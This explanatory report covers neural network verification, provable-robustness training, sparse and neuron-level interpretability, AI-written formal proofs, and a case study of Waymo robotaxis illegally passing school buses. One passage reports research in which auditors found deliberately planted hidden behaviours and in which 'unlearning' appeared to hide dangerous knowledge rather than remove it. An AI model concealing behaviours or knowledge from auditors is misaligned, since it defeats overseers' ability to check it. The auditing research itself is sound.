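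The properties being verified are also limited, since most concern tiny changes to one picture. In one group of competition problems, for example, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The National Academies committee points out that realistic shifts, such as a change in the weather, often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels. Researchers can instead train a second network to generate a realistic change and then verify both networks together, but the value of the proof then depends on how accurately the second network imitates the change. Six tools settled all 72 problems of this kind, in which handwritten digits were slanted.

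A proof about one photograph also does not apply to the next one. If a verifier proves a classifier robust on 66% of test pictures, an operator can expect a similar share for new pictures only when they resemble the test set. The operator could run the verifier on every new input, but a proof can take minutes, which is too slow for a moving car.

Verifiers also contain errors. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best reported 123. Other tools can expose a false proof by finding a counterexample, but the designers of the transformer problems had already removed the images for which they could find one. In other groups of problems, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

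### Training for provable robustness

Developers can make proofs easier by training the network for them. In training for provable robustness, the algorithm calculates the range of outputs that small changes to each picture could produce, and reduces the worst error in that range. This favours networks whose ranges stay narrow, so the verifier needs fewer splits. A common version minimises

(1 − α) × error on the worst change found + α × worst error the ranges allow

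A larger α makes proofs easier but usually lowers ordinary accuracy, because the network is also trained to avoid errors that no real picture would cause. These errors arise because the ranges include combinations of values that can never occur together, as in the example with a and b.

Ladner and colleagues report current results for networks trained this way. The last column shows the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

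| Picture collection | Permitted change, out of 255 levels | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The best ordinary networks reach 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network with proofs against changes of 2 levels scores about 16 percentage points lower, and one with proofs against changes of 8 levels scores about 42 points lower. Some of this gap arises because the provable networks are small, with only seven layers. But the second network is wrong on more than four in ten unaltered pictures, which would be unacceptable in most uses, and a change of 8 levels is still hard for a person to notice.

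Even after this training, the proofs take a lot of computation. Across six such networks and 60,000 problems, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each. These unfinished attempts alone took about 35 days. Timeouts also leave developers unsure how robust a network is. On CIFAR-10, a wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) than the one in the first row but a lower proved share (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its pictures, so the true share of robust answers could be anywhere between 60.3% and about 75%.

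### Networks with most connections removed

Training can also aim for a network that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others, so tracing one decision soon means following thousands of small influences. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, describes language models trained with nearly all connection weights set to zero. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

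The researchers tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability, and studied the circuit that remained. In the quotation circuit, one unit detects that a quotation has started and another detects whether the mark is single or double. A later step copies this information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can follow the whole process. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

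OpenAI estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros, so better hardware or software might reduce the difference. The researchers also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits readable.

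They suggested two ways to work around the extra computation. Developers could build sparse models only for important narrow tasks, or train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learn translations between their internal numbers. A person could then study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. Early experiments with these translations partly worked, but an auditor would have to show that the sparse model matches the one in use, including on unfamiliar inputs.

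### Are ordinary networks readable already?

Developers would not need to spend extra computation on sparse models if people could read ordinary ones. Researchers have generally thought this impossible because a single unit, or neuron, often seems to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied.

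*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of this claim by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" when a question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who studied only the inputs would find this neuron confusing, but its effect is the same both times. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

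These findings could greatly reduce the computation an audit needs, because nobody has to retrain the model. But they don't yet make a model traceable. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, or 3.3 million roles to describe if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The 2–4% that nobody understands would amount to at least 65,000 roles. An auditor also has to know how the neurons work together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons one model needs at a time. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 active candidates in each layer raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In a model with 40 layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons for each short piece of text.

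That number seems to grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to limit the rise in error to the same small amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may therefore be easier to read in larger models, but decisions may take longer to trace.

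A readable description can also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard statistical analysis produced apparent signs of emotion in a dead fish. Tigges and colleagues checked their results against random directions inside the network and tested whether their descriptions could predict when a neuron would activate, which answers some of this criticism.

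A more serious gap for brittleness is that researchers write these descriptions from samples of text. A neuron that responds only to stop signs in the sample might respond to something else in an unfamiliar input. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that a main purpose of such research was to anticipate behaviour in new situations, and that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

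The best evidence that reading neurons is useful in practice comes from finding deliberately planted faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. However, individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so. Reading neurons is therefore a promising way to look for shortcuts before release, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

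### Proofs written by AI

Proving properties of ordinary software used to be too expensive for most projects. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs.

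Claude turned these tests, which each cover one input, into general statements. The proof shows that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proof or trust Claude, because the Rocq proof checker, a separate program, checks every step.

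The comparison with seL4 is loose because that proof also covered what the software should do, not only how it should avoid crashing. More importantly for learned systems, programmers wrote the rules in the 123 libraries. Claude could also prove memory safety for the software that runs a neural network, but the proof would hold whatever the network's parameters were, so it would not show whether a network that reads scans can detect tumours.

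A proof about the tumours would need a precise statement of what a tumour looks like in an image, which nobody has. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about ordinary software. They discuss a case in which Claude wrote a formal model of one of Anthropic's programs and produced 16 fixes from a few short instructions. The faults were real, but a proof covers only the formal model and the stated requirements. As proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining work is stating the right requirements.

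AI can still reduce the work of auditing in less direct ways. It can write proofs for the gates and fallbacks that surround a learned component, where engineers can state the requirements, and it can write better verifiers for networks. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, a product of years of research, and received no penalties for wrong answers. A better verifier needs fewer splits, but each remaining split can still double the number of cases.

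For some tasks, a developer could also replace the network with an ordinary program that a language model writes and proves correct. The language model can remain opaque because the proof checker does not rely on it. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. This works for compression because a document defines the correct result, but no such document exists for recognising a pedestrian.

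## How did the remedies work when robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses?

The law on stopped school buses is much easier to state than a description of a tumour. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's robotaxis broke this rule repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. The company repaired the software, collected data with real buses and had its cars ask people for advice, but the violations continued for months.

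### A software update exposed the fault

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars slowed or stopped correctly for a bus, then started moving again while the bus's signals were still on. The cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software sometimes calculated that a waiting car might be in the bus's way and moved the car on.

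This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The new predictions introduced the fault by making the software treat some waiting cars as obstructions. Tests of the prediction method alone could easily have missed this, because the method could be more accurate on average and still trigger the older feature at the wrong moment.

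The faulty release does not explain every violation. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, which suggests that at least one occurred before August.

Waymo found the first event it attributes to the fault through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

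The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the video from its bus cameras. The cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, an official says in the station's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo's recall report linked only 12 citations to the fault, so some of the 19 violations may have had other causes.

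### The repair and the recall

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to install a correction without waiting for its next regular release, and it did so in stages between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for a bus over staying still while the bus's signals are on.

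On 20 November, Austin ISD complained to Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had written that updates were in place to resolve the issue. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But all five violations happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software, so the cars may still have had the old version. Waymo had reassured the district too early, but these five cases do not prove that the correction failed.

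A violation on 1 December is better evidence because every car had the update by then. The district said a Waymo car passed a bus that was boarding students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after NHTSA asked in a 24 November email whether it planned one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall did not change how the cars drove, because Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them. It was useful because it put the cause and the remedy on public record, so that the regulator could later check whether the remedy had worked.

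The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have prevented violations during those hours even if nobody understood their cause, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including times when many people commute. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo did restrict its service later, when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

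### Four hours of data collection

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed.

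Waymo may not yet have used the data to update its cars, so those violations do not show that the data were useless. But the dataset was small. If each encounter with a bus took two minutes, the two cars could have recorded 240 encounters, whereas Zheng and colleagues added about 17,000 examples to improve one kind of lane change. A parking lot also lacks the oncoming traffic, junctions and hurrying children of a real bus stop.

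The session may have addressed a different problem from the one in the recall. Recordings of seven makes of bus can help a car recognise lights and stop arms, but the recalled software had often recognised the bus and then prioritised the wrong action. However, in March 2026 Waymo was still working with the district on tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns (School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*, 2026), so recognising the signals was apparently still a concern.

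### A wrong answer from a remote agent

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the best-documented violation. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

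The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and there was no crash.

Both the software and its human fallback failed in this incident. In daylight and clear weather, the software could not confirm on its own that an ordinary school bus had its signals on. It did detect its own uncertainty, keep the car still and request help, as a monitor should. The person who responded then gave the wrong answer, and nothing checked that answer before the car moved.

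A gate could have guarded more strongly against an agent's wrong "No", which may send the car towards children, than against a wrong "Yes", which makes it wait longer than necessary. For example, Waymo could keep a car still whenever its software estimates at least a 10% chance that the signals are on, whatever the agent answers. Some cars would then wait behind parked buses and hold up traffic. Waymo could also require two agents to agree. If each wrongly answered "No" 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so only once in 10,000 cases. But two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake, and the company would need twice as much staff time for these questions.

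The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. School Bus Fleet attributes the violation to human error in its headline, but the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It is also examining other incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### Did the repair reduce the violations?

The first figures from Austin were inconclusive. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, five more than in its November letter. If holidays left about five weeks of school between the two counts, the earlier rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight more. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

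On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

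Even if most incidents happened after the repair, that does not prove the repair had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in use for about 13 weeks, and perhaps 36 weeks of school followed before the query opened. Suppose the cars had one incident a week before the repair, and the number of cars and their mileage stayed the same.

| Weekly rate after the repair | Incidents before | Incidents after | Share after |
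|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 | 36 | 73% |
| Half as high | 13 | 18 | 58% |
| One third as high | 13 | 12 | 48% |

Even if a repair had halved the rate of incidents, most of them would still have happened after it. If the cars also drove more miles each week, the rate per mile could have fallen even more.

This calculation assumes that incidents continued until November 2026, but Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. If the incidents also stopped then, those after the November correction all happened during about 15 school weeks, and they still outnumbered those in the 13 weeks before it. The weekly rate could then have fallen by no more than about 13%. In that case, the November correction did little, and something Waymo did later worked much better.

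The absence of citations would be strong evidence that the cars later improved. At Austin's original rate of 1.5 violations a week, about 20 weeks of school after March would have produced around 30, so chance could not explain a count of zero. But citations depend on officials acting on camera footage, and a car can pass a bus that has no camera. Waymo has also not identified which change made the difference.

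NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examined the filing. Nobody outside Waymo and the agency can therefore tell which of these readings is right. The total must include incidents missing from Austin's early figures, since 19 of the district's first 24 violations came before the repair was complete. If NHTSA counted all 19, at least 20 others must have come after the repair.

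The causes of these incidents matter as much as their number. If cars still move off to clear the way for a bus, the November correction was faulty. If they fail to recognise the signals, Waymo needs better data or sensors. If remote agents give wrong answers, retraining the driving software will not help unless it reduces how often the cars send them requests. A remote agent's wrong answer at least partly caused the incident on 12 January, but nobody has published how many other incidents had this cause.

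### Were the cars worse than human drivers?

People pass stopped school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, that is about 194 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week made up about one in 130 violations. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

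Human drivers also seem to respond to penalties. The district saw 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it put cameras on all its buses in 2024, and Hafezizadeh attributes part of the fall since then to fewer repeat offenders. A fine affects one driver, whereas a software correction reaches every Waymo car within days. Until a correction works, though, the whole fleet can repeat the same mistake.

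In its recall filing, Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. By itself this is weak evidence of safety, since 19 passes without a collision would be compatible with an underlying collision rate of up to 15% per pass. Waymo's better argument is that its pedestrian detection kept working while the cars passed the buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA is investigating that collision separately.

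Waymo's claim that its cars outperform people around school buses depends on how often the cars encounter a bus. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). Waymo's recall report does not include it.
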